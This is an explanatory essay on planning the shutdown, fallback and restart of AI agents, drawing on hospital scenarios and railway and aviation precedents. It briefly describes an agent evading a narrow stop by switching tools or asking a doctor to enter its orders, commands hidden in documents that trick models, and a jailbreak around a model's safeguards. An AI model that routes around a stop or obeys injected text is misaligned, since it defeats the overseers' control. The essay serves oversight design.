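In some reactors, two chemicals give off heat as they combine, and a pump circulates water to cool them. If an operator cuts all the power, the pump stops but the reaction continues. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. It would be safer to close the valves that feed in the chemicals first, and keep the pump and stirrer running until the reaction has died down. In general, operators should shut off whatever adds to a hazard before they shut off whatever controls it.

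US workplace safety law accounts for the damage a shutdown can do. Perez notes that even when a federal court halts an operation because of an imminent danger, the halt must take place "in a safe and orderly manner".

Shutting down an AI agent may cause harm if the agent is helping to contain a hazard it also contributes to. Suppose a hospital's agent has ordered an insulin infusion for a patient and sends the nurse an hourly reminder to check his blood sugar. If the supervisor shuts down the whole agent, the infusion pump keeps running but the reminders stop, and the patient's blood sugar could fall dangerously low. The hospital should block new orders at once but keep the reminders going until a nurse has taken over. Since the agent is under suspicion, a simple separate program should send them.

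A bank has a similar problem if its agent has bought shares and is about to make a second trade to protect against a fall in their price. A shutdown between the two trades leaves the bank with a risk it never meant to take. Designers should look in advance for any action that is safe only if another follows. On a larger scale, The Indian Express (2026) reports that abruptly shutting down AI systems could disrupt daily life because power grids and financial systems are so interconnected.

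### Cutting off or winding down

An orderly wind-down takes time, and an agent that is doing harm may do more of it in the meantime. A rough comparison is:

harm from winding down = rate of harmful actions × length of wind-down × harm per action

harm from cutting off = number of unfinished tasks × harm from abandoning each one

Suppose the agent has 12 unfinished tasks and abandoning each would do 2 points of harm, or 24 in total. Winding down takes 60 seconds, and each harmful action the agent takes in that time does 5 points of harm. If it takes one every 10 seconds, winding down does 30 points of harm, so cutting it off is better. If it takes one every 30 seconds, winding down does only 10 points of harm, so winding down is better. This generously assumes that an agent that has just gone wrong will finish its tasks correctly.

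It is often better to treat new work differently from work already under way. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator grounded the model on 13 March 2019 with immediate effect. According to Perez, the order barred new flights but let aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing, so no pilot had to do anything drastic mid-flight.

The hospital's gateway could likewise refuse all new tasks as soon as the supervisor presses the button. Staff, or a small separate program, could then use the log to close unfinished tasks without the agent. If only the agent can finish a task safely, the gateway could give it ten more seconds and allow only the requests needed for that task, much as a category 1 stop keeps a machine's power on while it slows. Agents rarely need this extra time to book beds, but they almost certainly need it when steering a vehicle.

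### The train behind

A train that stops unexpectedly endangers the train behind it. Signals normally allow only one train at a time onto each stretch of track, but early railways found that fixed signals could not always warn the next driver of a stalled train, so its crew had to go back down the line to give the warning themselves.

They used detonators, small explosive charges that clipped onto the rail and went off under a passing wheel. Edward Alfred Cowper had invented them in 1841. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, the guard at the rear of a stopped train had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile (1.2 km) unless he reached a signal box first. He had to place one detonator at a quarter of a mile, one at half a mile, and three at three-quarters of a mile or beyond.

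A driver who set off a detonator had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If he saw no further signal, the rules required him to treat its absence as a danger signal, because the guard might have been injured or his lamp might have gone out.

The system's weakness was the time the guard spent walking. At three miles an hour, he needed 15 minutes to cover three-quarters of a mile, so a train ten minutes behind would meet him at the half-mile point. Faster trains needed more room to brake, so the guard had to walk even farther. Railways eventually turned to radio, lineside telephones and the track circuit operating clip.

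A track circuit detects trains by passing an electric current through the rails. A track circuit clip is a short wire that a crew member attaches across both rails, which makes the signalling system register that stretch as occupied. The signals protecting it then change to stop without anyone having to answer a call or make a decision.

Other systems can also depend on the hospital's agent. Suppose an ambulance service's dispatch software reads the hospital's list of free beds, which the agent keeps up to date. When the agent stops at 2:00, the list shows six free beds. By 3:00 staff have filled all six, but the list still shows them as free and ambulances keep arriving.

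The hospital and the ambulance service could borrow both railway solutions. Following the rule about silence, the dispatch software could treat any bed count more than five minutes old as unknown and prompt the dispatcher to phone the hospital. The stop button could also change the published count to "unconfirmed", as the clip changes the signals, so that the supervisor doesn't have to remember whom to warn. Both are worth having, because the button's message won't arrive if the network link is down.

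Treating silence as danger can also spread a shutdown. If every system that lost contact with the hospital's agent halted itself, the systems that depended on those would halt next, and one false stop could disable a whole region. False stops are a familiar problem on railways. Perez reports that the British operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Most systems connected to an agent should respond to its silence by asking a person, and only the most dangerous functions should halt automatically.

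On current train carriages, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations the driver decides whether to continue to the next one, where people can get off safely. This works only if passengers know that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. Staff who stop an AI agent may take similar risks if they see no response, for instance by unplugging the pharmacy system. The stop button should immediately show them that the stop has begun and which parts of it are complete.

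### Lac-Mégantic, 2013

A system can also become dangerous after it has stopped. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil reached Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer parked it for the night on a downhill slope, set seven hand brakes and left only the lead locomotive running. Its compressor supplied air to the locomotives' air brakes, which also helped hold the train.

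Railway rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train, and the engineer had to test that they could. But he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so seven hand brakes appeared to be enough. The company's own rules called for at least nine, and the board later concluded that the train needed between 17 and 26 hand brakes.

After he left, the lead locomotive caught fire. According to the board's full report, *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the emergency fuel cut-off shut down the locomotive and put out the fire. Firefighters also switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both actions followed railway instructions. A track foreman with no background in operating locomotives came to the scene. He and the firefighters discussed the train with a traffic controller and then went home.

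With no engine running, the compressor no longer replaced the air that leaked from the brakes. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The emergency stop worked as a response to the fire, but the engine was also helping to hold the train on the hill, and the shutdown removed that holding force. The brakes on each car were a backup, since they apply automatically when the pressure in the brake pipe drops. But the air leaked at only about 1 pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger them. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada identified 18 causes and contributing factors, including a poor engine repair and inadequate training, so the shutdown was far from the only cause.

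An AI agent can easily acquire a job like the engine's. Suppose the hospital's agent renews the login that connects the paging system to the network, because a technician once found that convenient. If the hospital shuts down the agent, the pagers work normally for an hour and then stop receiving messages when the login expires. By then, the technician may have gone home. The hospital should list everything that depends on the agent's program, accounts and server, including jobs that nobody meant it to have.

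The engineer's brake test also has an equivalent. If staff practise working without the agent while it still updates the bed list in the background, the drill will make their manual procedures look better than they are. A realistic drill would switch the agent off completely, for long enough that any login it renews would expire. Alarms should respond to low levels as well as sudden drops. An alarm that sounds only when paging traffic halves within a minute would miss a slow decline, just as the automatic brakes missed the slow leak.

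In response to the accident, Transport Canada prohibited railways from leaving a locomotive coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on main track, and the board recommended extra physical defences against runaway trains. The equivalent for the hospital would be to have someone who understands the agent stay until the stopped system has proved stable.

### When one channel can stop everything

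The head office of a group of 40 hospitals may want a single channel that can stop every agent at once. This would be valuable if the same fault appeared everywhere. But a mistaken command, or a faulty update to the channel's software, could also stop them all.

In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled Windows computers around the world. The outage shows how far one central change can reach, although it involved neither an AI agent nor a stop command. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was wide because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

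Recovery was much slower than the failure. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to apply the recommended workaround by hand on each computer unless their administrators could automate it. If each computer took ten minutes, ten technicians at a hospital would need 50 hours of continuous work to fix 3,000 computers by hand.

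A central channel can look safer than it is if the group only counts false stops. Suppose each of the 40 hospitals has its own stop that misfires once every two years. The group has 20 false stops a year, but usually one at a time, so ambulances can go to the next hospital. If a central channel misfires once in ten years and halts all 40 hospitals, the average is only four hospital stoppages a year. But all 40 happen on the same night, so ambulances have no other hospital to go to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the broader point that institutions that rely on shared models or infrastructure may fail together.

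The shutdown channel can also prevent a needed stop. If only head office can shut down agents, a hospital that loses its connection to head office can't stop its own agent. The Indian Express says hackers might exploit a kill switch built into an AI system's software.

The group can keep most of the benefit of a central channel if each hospital also has a local button that works without it. Head office should test updates to the channel's software at one hospital before installing them at the others, even though a stop command may have to reach all 40 at once. After the outage, Microsoft stressed the importance of safe deployment and disaster recovery. A renewal server shared by all 40 hospitals needs the same precautions.

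### How much to stop

The supervisor also has to choose the scope of the stop.

| Scope | Suits | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| One function, such as medication orders | A fault that affects only that function | The fault may also affect functions that are still running |
| One agent | A fault in that agent's program, data or settings | Other agents may share the fault or continue its work |
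| Every agent | A fault that is spreading or that nobody can locate | All of the agents' work stops at once |

Regulators have used both narrow and wide stops. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature. As Perez describes it, the recall was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. The problem was confined to that feature. When the US regulator grounded the 737 MAX, it had not determined the cause, so it could not limit the order to one part or one group of aircraft.

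Sometimes the boundary of a shutdown is clear but nobody can act on it. In June 2026, for example, a government order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone.

A narrow stop can also fail if the agent works around it. Perez warns that an agent cut off from one tool may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. For example, if the supervisor blocks the agent's access to the pharmacy system but not to messaging, the agent might message a junior doctor and ask her to enter the same orders. The stop has to cover every route to the harmful result, and a tired supervisor at two in the morning probably won't think of them all.

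Suppose the medication orders are wrong and the bed bookings look right. Stopping the bookings as well does at least 5 points of harm, because staff need an hour to restart them. Leaving them on while someone checks them does no harm if they are right. If they are wrong, they do 40 points of harm an hour during the check, and the hospital then has to stop them anyway. With a 15-minute check, that is 10 points from the bad bookings and 5 from stopping them, so leaving the bookings on is the better choice if the chance that they are wrong is below one in three. If the check takes an hour, the total is 45 points, and the chance has to be below one in nine.

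A quick check of a few bookings can show that the fault has spread, but finding no errors is weak evidence that it hasn't. If one booking in 20 is wrong, a random sample of ten has only a 40% chance of including a wrong one. Staff would need to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

When nobody knows how far the harm extends, it is safer to stop everything except what staff have cleared. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a similar choice for governments that want to halt dangerous AI development. They could shut off AI chips completely or, if verification methods are good enough, allow some verified workloads. In the hospital, the agent might keep its permission to read the bed list, because a technician can confirm in a minute that the permission doesn't let it change anything.

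## How does the institution keep working after the stop, and when may the system return?

After the supervisor stops the hospital's agent, patients still need beds and drugs, so staff have to do its work some other way until it can safely return. How well they can manage without it affects whether anyone stops it in the first place.

### Why a good fallback makes people readier to stop

Suppose the supervisor has seen two odd doses and thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is making a serious mistake. If it is, leaving it on until morning will do 100 points of harm, so the expected harm is 30 points. If nobody on the night shift can file orders or book beds without the agent, stopping it will do 50 points of harm, and she should leave it on. If staff have practised working without it and stopping it will do only 10 points of harm, she should stop it on the same evidence.

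This assumes that she weighs the consequences calmly. In practice she may be more reluctant to stop the agent than those consequences warrant, because colleagues can more easily blame her for a disruption she caused than for an error by the agent that she didn't act on. A good fallback makes a mistaken stop less harmful and less embarrassing, and it relieves some of the pressure to restart. If nurses are walking from ward to ward counting beds, managers will want the agent back by morning, whether or not anyone has found the fault.

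Many organisations lack both parts of this arrangement. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey by Kiteworks, which sells security products and so has an interest in a high number. In that survey, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some health systems now design an AI tool's kill switch before they launch the tool. The fallback is also easiest to design before launch, because the people who used to do the work still remember how.

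### The forms of fallback

A hospital can hand the agent's work to people, to simpler software or to another supplier's AI model, or it can do less of the work. The times below are rough estimates for a hospital that has prepared in advance.

| Fallback | Switching time | Running cost | Faults it may share with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 10 to 30 minutes, longer if staff have to come in from home | High: extra staff and regular practice | Wrong patient records |
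| Simpler software | A few minutes | Low, but someone has to maintain it | Wrong records or drug tables, the same servers and network |
| Second supplier's model | Seconds to minutes | A second contract and a second round of testing | Wrong records, the same instructions, gateway and attacks |
| Reduced service | Minutes to decide, hours to tell patients | Little beforehand, but patients wait during the stop | Few, unless staff use the agent's own list to decide who waits |

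Manual work is the best fallback for situations nobody planned for, but it is slow. If the agent files 120 medication orders an hour and eight clinicians can each write ten an hour, the backlog grows by 40 orders an hour and reaches 240 after six hours. If a third of the orders can safely wait until the next day, the clinicians can keep up with the other 80 an hour. Combining manual work with reduced service therefore works well, provided that someone decides beforehand which orders can wait.

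Simpler software might assign each patient the first clean bed of the right type. It would not account for the fact that a confused patient ought to be near the nurses' station, but it follows fixed rules, and a persuasive sentence in a referral letter cannot make it break them.

A second supplier's model is the most tempting option because it can do nearly everything the agent did. It works well when the first supplier has an outage. When the agent was stopped for causing harm, the second model's value depends on the cause, which staff may not know yet. The second model may well be fine if the first model was at fault, but if the patient records are mixed up, it reads the same records and may produce the same wrong dose.

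The second model may also be open to the same attack as the first. AI models can mistake text they are supposed to process for instructions, and attackers exploit this by hiding commands in ordinary documents. If a letter in the records system tricked the first model into cancelling orders, it may trick the second one too.

The stop button closes the gateway, so a fallback model that uses the same gateway can't reach the pharmacy either. Staff might be tempted to reopen the gateway or give the fallback model a direct connection, but either would undo part of the stop. The fallback model therefore needs its own route, with its own credentials and its own stop.

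Some suppliers switch customers to a weaker model automatically. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis, in *Gartner First Takes*, advise organisations to choose a fallback for each task based on the task's risk instead of accepting the supplier's default. The hospital might let a weaker model draft bed bookings but leave medication orders to people.

A weaker model from the same supplier may be unavailable too. Enterprise DNA's *A fourth Claude platform-wide outage in under three weeks* describes an August 2026 outage that reportedly affected four of Anthropic's models at once. Different suppliers can also fail on the same day. According to ITWeb's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down*, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding on 3 September 2026, apparently for different reasons. Both sources have a commercial interest, so they are better as examples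 than as evidence of how often such outages happen.

A backup supplier, like a duplicate valve in a chemical plant, gives much less protection if even a small share of failures have a common cause. If two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from shared causes, such as an outage at a cloud company that both use, both are down at once for more than nine hours a year.

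### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest real test of these arrangements so far began with a government order. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

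On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own announcements give the following timeline for the next day, in US Eastern time:

- **Early in the day:** officials spoke with Anthropic for hours and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model, according to one official.
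- **1 p.m.:** the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company, who says that the caller gave no details of the threat.
- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received the written directive.
- **About 10 p.m.:** users lost access to Fable 5.

The widely quoted figure of 90 minutes therefore comes from one side's account of a phone call. The models stayed online for about nine hours after that call and less than five hours after the written order, and customers received no notice.

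According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

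Anthropic disputed the danger, finding that less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. A government testing centre examined the safeguards before Fable 5 returned.

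Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic restored it on its own services first and on other companies' cloud platforms later. For the first week, many subscribers could use only half of their usual weekly allowance on Fable 5 before paying extra.

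Few effects on institutions have been documented. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies rushed to swap in rival models. Notion, which makes office software, had less trouble. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026), a copy of Notion's status notice, shows that about an hour after the withdrawal the company was switching customers' custom agents to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Notion classed the incident as minor.

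The medical evidence is even thinner. In Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, a researcher at an Indian health-AI laboratory says his team abandoned plans to test Fable 5 on medical benchmarks and went back to Opus 4.8. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a claim that unnamed British hospitals were piloting the withdrawn technology. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders argued the withdrawal disarmed defenders. They may be right, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

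The small number of documented effects isn't very reassuring, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. One founder told Mint that after a month, people would have built workflows, teams and budgets around the model. The episode shows that a supplier's model can become unavailable in an evening, but we can learn little from it about what would happen to a hospital that had used the model for a year.

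The withdrawal exposed another kind of shared fault. *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), a University of Surrey press release, describes a white paper on what other countries should do about such withdrawals. The white paper cautions against treating open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, as a complete answer. The US has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both a country's main supply and its fallback. A hospital outside the US with two American suppliers is therefore better protected against a technical failure than against an export order.

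Astroyogi, a company quoted by Mint, routes different tasks to different suppliers and keeps switching between them. As a side effect, staff learn during ordinary work whether each alternative is any good.

### When hospitals lose their computers

Hospitals have much more experience with losing ordinary computers than with losing AI agents. In October 2026, systems at more than 12 Boston-area hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group went down around noon and stayed down for most of the day. WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026) reports that staff switched to paper and that care continued except for some elective outpatient procedures. Mass General Brigham said the outage was not a cyberattack.

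One patient recovering from surgery was due to move to another centre but had to stay because staff couldn't complete his electronic documents. When a bed-booking agent is shut down, the manual procedure has to cover discharges and transfers as well as admissions, because a patient who can't leave keeps the next patient waiting.

Cyberattacks have caused longer outages. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, software that locks files so that attackers can demand payment, disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. Many of these trusts were not infected, but some of those had shut down systems as a precaution. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care.

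Suddenly losing computer systems can be fatal for hospital patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) matched records of ransomware attacks on US hospitals with Medicare claims. The number of patients treated fell by roughly a fifth in the first week, and patients already in hospital when an attack began were more likely to die there.

These attacks took away records, laboratory systems and sometimes email. All of these would still work after the hospital stopped its agent, so a well-planned stop should do much less harm. The harm could come closer to these figures if the agent had become the only practical way to use those systems.

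### Whether staff can still do the work

Plans for manual work assume that people are still as good at it as they were before the AI system arrived. The best-known evidence against this comes from Poland, where four endoscopy centres introduced AI that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers only examinations that doctors did without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

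Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 60 patients per 1,000 examined. The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned to find adenomas before the rate fell.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because it is observational and had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the study could not adjust for. The centres also did many more colonoscopies after they began using AI, so heavier workloads could explain part of the drop. The study covers 19 doctors doing one visual task, which is not much like booking beds.

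It is still a good reason to measure how well staff now work without the agent, instead of relying on figures from before it arrived. A fall like the one in Poland would not show in daily work, because the AI is usually on.

An institution can also lose a skill by losing the people who had it. *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, in IBTimes UK, describes a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half. In the survey, 32% said their organisations had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for the same role. Of these managers, 40% cited knowledge or context that AI could not replace. The figures rely on managers' own accounts, and a staffing firm benefits from rehiring. A company that wrongly cuts a role can recruit again over several months, but a hospital that stops its agent has to manage immediately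 with the staff on shift.

### What drills should measure

A drill that ends with everyone agreeing it went well is not much use to the supervisor, who needs to know what a stop would cost. The hospital should record:

- how long it takes from the stop to the first order that staff file by hand
- how many orders staff complete each hour, compared with how many patients need
- how many of those orders are wrong
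- how long urgent orders wait
- how long it takes to enter the paper orders into the records system afterwards.

Someone independent should check the error count, such as a pharmacist who later reviews a sample of the orders. Otherwise a team could look fast by being careless. The hospital should also compare the error rate with the agent's usual rate, because stopping an agent for a slight fault is hard to justify if staff make more mistakes without it.

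Drills also have to include enough people. If 90 clinicians might be on duty during a night-time stop and each drill involves six, monthly drills take 15 months to include everyone. Having each clinician work without the agent for part of one ordinary shift a month would preserve skills better than drills. It would also produce a regular record of unaided performance, which the Polish centres could have used to spot a decline early.

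The hospital should also test who gives instructions. The UK's health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had not tested it locally before WannaCry. The National Audit Office found that when the attack came, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Some staff could not use email and communicated by personal phone.

Most drills last a few hours, but Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. If manual ordering takes eight clinicians on each of three daily shifts, 19 days would require 456 clinician shifts that the hospital had planned for other work. Manual work may be the right fallback for the first night but unrealistic by the third week. The plan should specify when staff will move to simpler software or another supplier's model, and the hospital should test that switch during a drill.

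### How the 737 MAX returned to service

Rules for restarting an AI system are harder to find than rules for stopping one. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found that none fully specifies when operation may resume. Aviation offers a detailed precedent in the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service.

Two of these aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. After the first crash, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), relied on a written procedure telling pilots how to recognise and counter the fault. The second crash came four months later, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft.

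The grounding lasted 20 months. The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what had to change before the agency would allow flights again. The new software compares two sensors instead of relying on one. If they disagree, MCAS does not activate. It can push the nose down only once per event, and only as far as pilots can overcome with the control column.

Besides installing new software, airlines had to separate some wiring on each aircraft, test its sensors and fly it without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. Pilots from several countries tried out the proposed training first. The FAA also decided to issue the airworthiness certificates for newly built aircraft itself, a job it had often delegated to Boeing.

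The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service gradually after the FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020. Airlines began flying passengers on it again in December, Europe's regulator approved its return in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023. In April 2021 airlines took dozens of the aircraft out of service again because of an electrical fault unrelated to MCAS, which shows that a system can pass every check on the fault that led to its shutdown and still have another.

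The FAA could wait because airlines could fall back on other aircraft and cancel some flights. This was expensive but did not endanger passengers. A hospital that can't treat patients without its agent could not wait 20 months, or perhaps even 20 hours.

The comparison has limits. Every 737 MAX with the same software responds the same way to the same sensor readings, so engineers can reproduce a failure and show that they have fixed it. An AI model may give different answers to the same request, and its supplier may change it without the hospital's knowledge.

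### Conditions for bringing the agent back

The logs should contain the information that the agent received before each wrong dose. To find the cause, engineers can feed this information to a disconnected copy of the agent and see whether the error happens again. If the cause was an outdated drug table, the copy will probably make the same mistake every time. If the error appears in only one run in ten, a single clean run after the fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Engineers need 29 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is now below one in ten.

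If nobody can reproduce or explain the error, the hospital could still bring the agent back with read-only access to records, or with a clinician approving every order. It should not restore full permissions just because the problem did not recur while the agent was off.

The fix needs checking before the system returns, because a hurried repair can cause a new failure, as the rollback did at Knight Capital. In CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026), a security executive warns that emergency updates go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency went down in 2026 while the agency was installing such updates.

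A fix can also change parts of the system that worked. When Fable 5 returned, requests blocked by the new classifier went to Opus 4.8, so a program that relied on Fable 5 on 12 June might get answers from a different model on 1 July. The hospital should therefore repeat all its acceptance tests, not only the one for the original fault.

The people who check the fix need more choices than yes and no. Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet have developed AEGIS, a framework for controlling changes to medical AI. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, it has four possible outcomes for a new version: approval, approval with conditions, referral for clinical review, or rejection. Approval with conditions would suit an agent that is reliable for adults but untested on children's doses. As with the FAA's certificates, someone other than the engineers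 who made the repair should decide.

Administrators should create new credentials rather than reactivate the old ones, because a forgotten copy of the agent's program could still hold the old credentials and would regain access too. This is also a good time to remove permissions the agent never used. Before reconnecting the agent, a technician should test that the old credentials still fail and that the emergency stop works with the new ones.

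The agent should stay off until clerks have entered all the orders that staff wrote on paper during the shutdown. The agent can't see those orders, so if it returned immediately, it might order a drug that a patient had already received or assign a patient to an occupied bed. If the agent has been off for nine hours and clinicians have written 80 orders an hour, 720 are on paper. Four clerks who each enter one order a minute can enter 240 an hour, but clinicians write 80 new ones in that time. The backlog therefore shrinks by 160 an hour and takes four and a half hours to clear.

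The agent's unfinished tasks also need attention. Some of the automated work that froze on 12 June could, in principle, have resumed on 1 July with instructions 19 days old. A request to move a patient may be dangerous after one day and is useless after 19. The hospital should cancel tasks in progress at the stop and have staff create new ones where patients still need them. Resetting the stop button should not restart anything, which is also ISO's rule for machines.

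**Access restored in stages.** The hospital could bring back medication orders as follows:

1. The agent receives live information, but its orders go into a file that no other system reads. Clinicians check them. At 120 an hour, it produces 3,000 orders in 25 hours. If none is wrong, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000 under those conditions. At 30 seconds an order, the checking takes 25 hours of clinicians' time.
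2. The agent files draft orders, and a clinician approves each one before it reaches the pharmacy.
3. The agent files orders without individual approval on one ward, during the day, with engineers on site and staff ready to take over.
4. The hospital adds other wards one at a time, and then nights.

The hospital should decide before the first stage what would send the agent back a stage and what would stop it completely. Otherwise the people judging whether one odd dose matters will be those who have just spent a week restoring the agent. Bed bookings can move through the stages faster because a nurse can usually correct a wrong one. Once the agent is handling bookings again, staff will have more time to check the medication orders.

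## When should the stop fire?

The supervisor will rarely know for certain that the agent is dangerous, and if she waits until she does, much of the harm will already have happened. She has to decide how likely the danger must be to justify stopping the agent. An engineer who sets an automatic trigger has to make the same decision in advance.

### The stopping threshold

The decision depends on two amounts. C is the cost of a false stop, such as delayed orders and extra staff on a night when nothing was wrong. H is the net harm that a justified stop prevents, meaning the harm the agent would have done minus the disruption that the stop causes. If p is the probability that the danger is real, stopping is worthwhile when

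p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a false stop costs the hospital $50,000 and a justified one prevents $950,000 of harm. The threshold is 50,000 / (50,000 + 950,000), or 5%. At 5%, the hospital makes 19 false stops for every justified one, and those 19 cost $950,000, the same amount the justified one saves.

This also explains why a practised fallback made the supervisor more willing to stop the agent. The fallback cut the harm of a stop from 50 points to 10, which lowered her threshold for stopping from 50% to 10%, well below her 30% suspicion.

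Nobody will know C and H exactly, but only their ratio matters, and a rough ratio is often good enough. The formula is least helpful when someone claims H is enormous. Perez notes that the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official who believes a model could cause a catastrophe can justify withdrawing it on a very small probability, and the same reasoning could justify withdrawing almost any capable model. The official should at least have to estimate p and C as well, so that others can challenge the estimates.

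### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the hospital's agent is dangerous in one hour out of 10,000. A monitor detects 99% of dangerous hours and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of safe ones. Over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous running, the hospital can expect 0.99 real alarms and 10 false ones. Any given alarm therefore has a 0.99 / 10.99, or about 9%, chance of being real.

A monitor can detect 99% of real dangers and still raise mostly false alarms. Safe hours far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

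Since 9% is above the 5% threshold, the supervisor should stop the agent every time the alarm sounds, even though about ten in eleven stops will be needless. The ten false stops cost $500,000, but the hospital prevents about $940,000 of harm on average.

The case for stopping the agent is narrow. If only one hour in 20,000 were dangerous, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to 4.7%, and she should not stop the agent on the alarm alone. Reducing false alarms would help most. Halving them raises the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to 17%, whereas raising detection from 99% to 100% barely changes it.

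A 99% detection rate is also optimistic. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running ten trials of each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight of them every time. If the hospital's monitor missed half of the dangerous hours and gave as many false alarms as before, an alarm would have a 4.8% chance of being real, just under the threshold. Attacks designed to evade a monitor are probably harder to detect than an outdated drug table, so a 50% detection rate may be too pessimistic for ordinary faults.

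### How staff learn to ignore the alarm

A supervisor who has answered five alarms has about a 62% chance of never having seen a real one. If all five were false, then each time she stopped the agent, woke a technician, had clinicians write orders by hand, and found nothing wrong. She might naturally conclude that the alarm is broken, even though it is working as designed.

If she then responds to only half the alarms, she makes half as many false stops but also misses half the real dangers that the monitor detects. The hospital loses half the benefit, or about $220,000 over the 14 months. Ignoring alarms helps only if she can tell which ones to ignore, and experience of false alarms alone doesn't teach her that.

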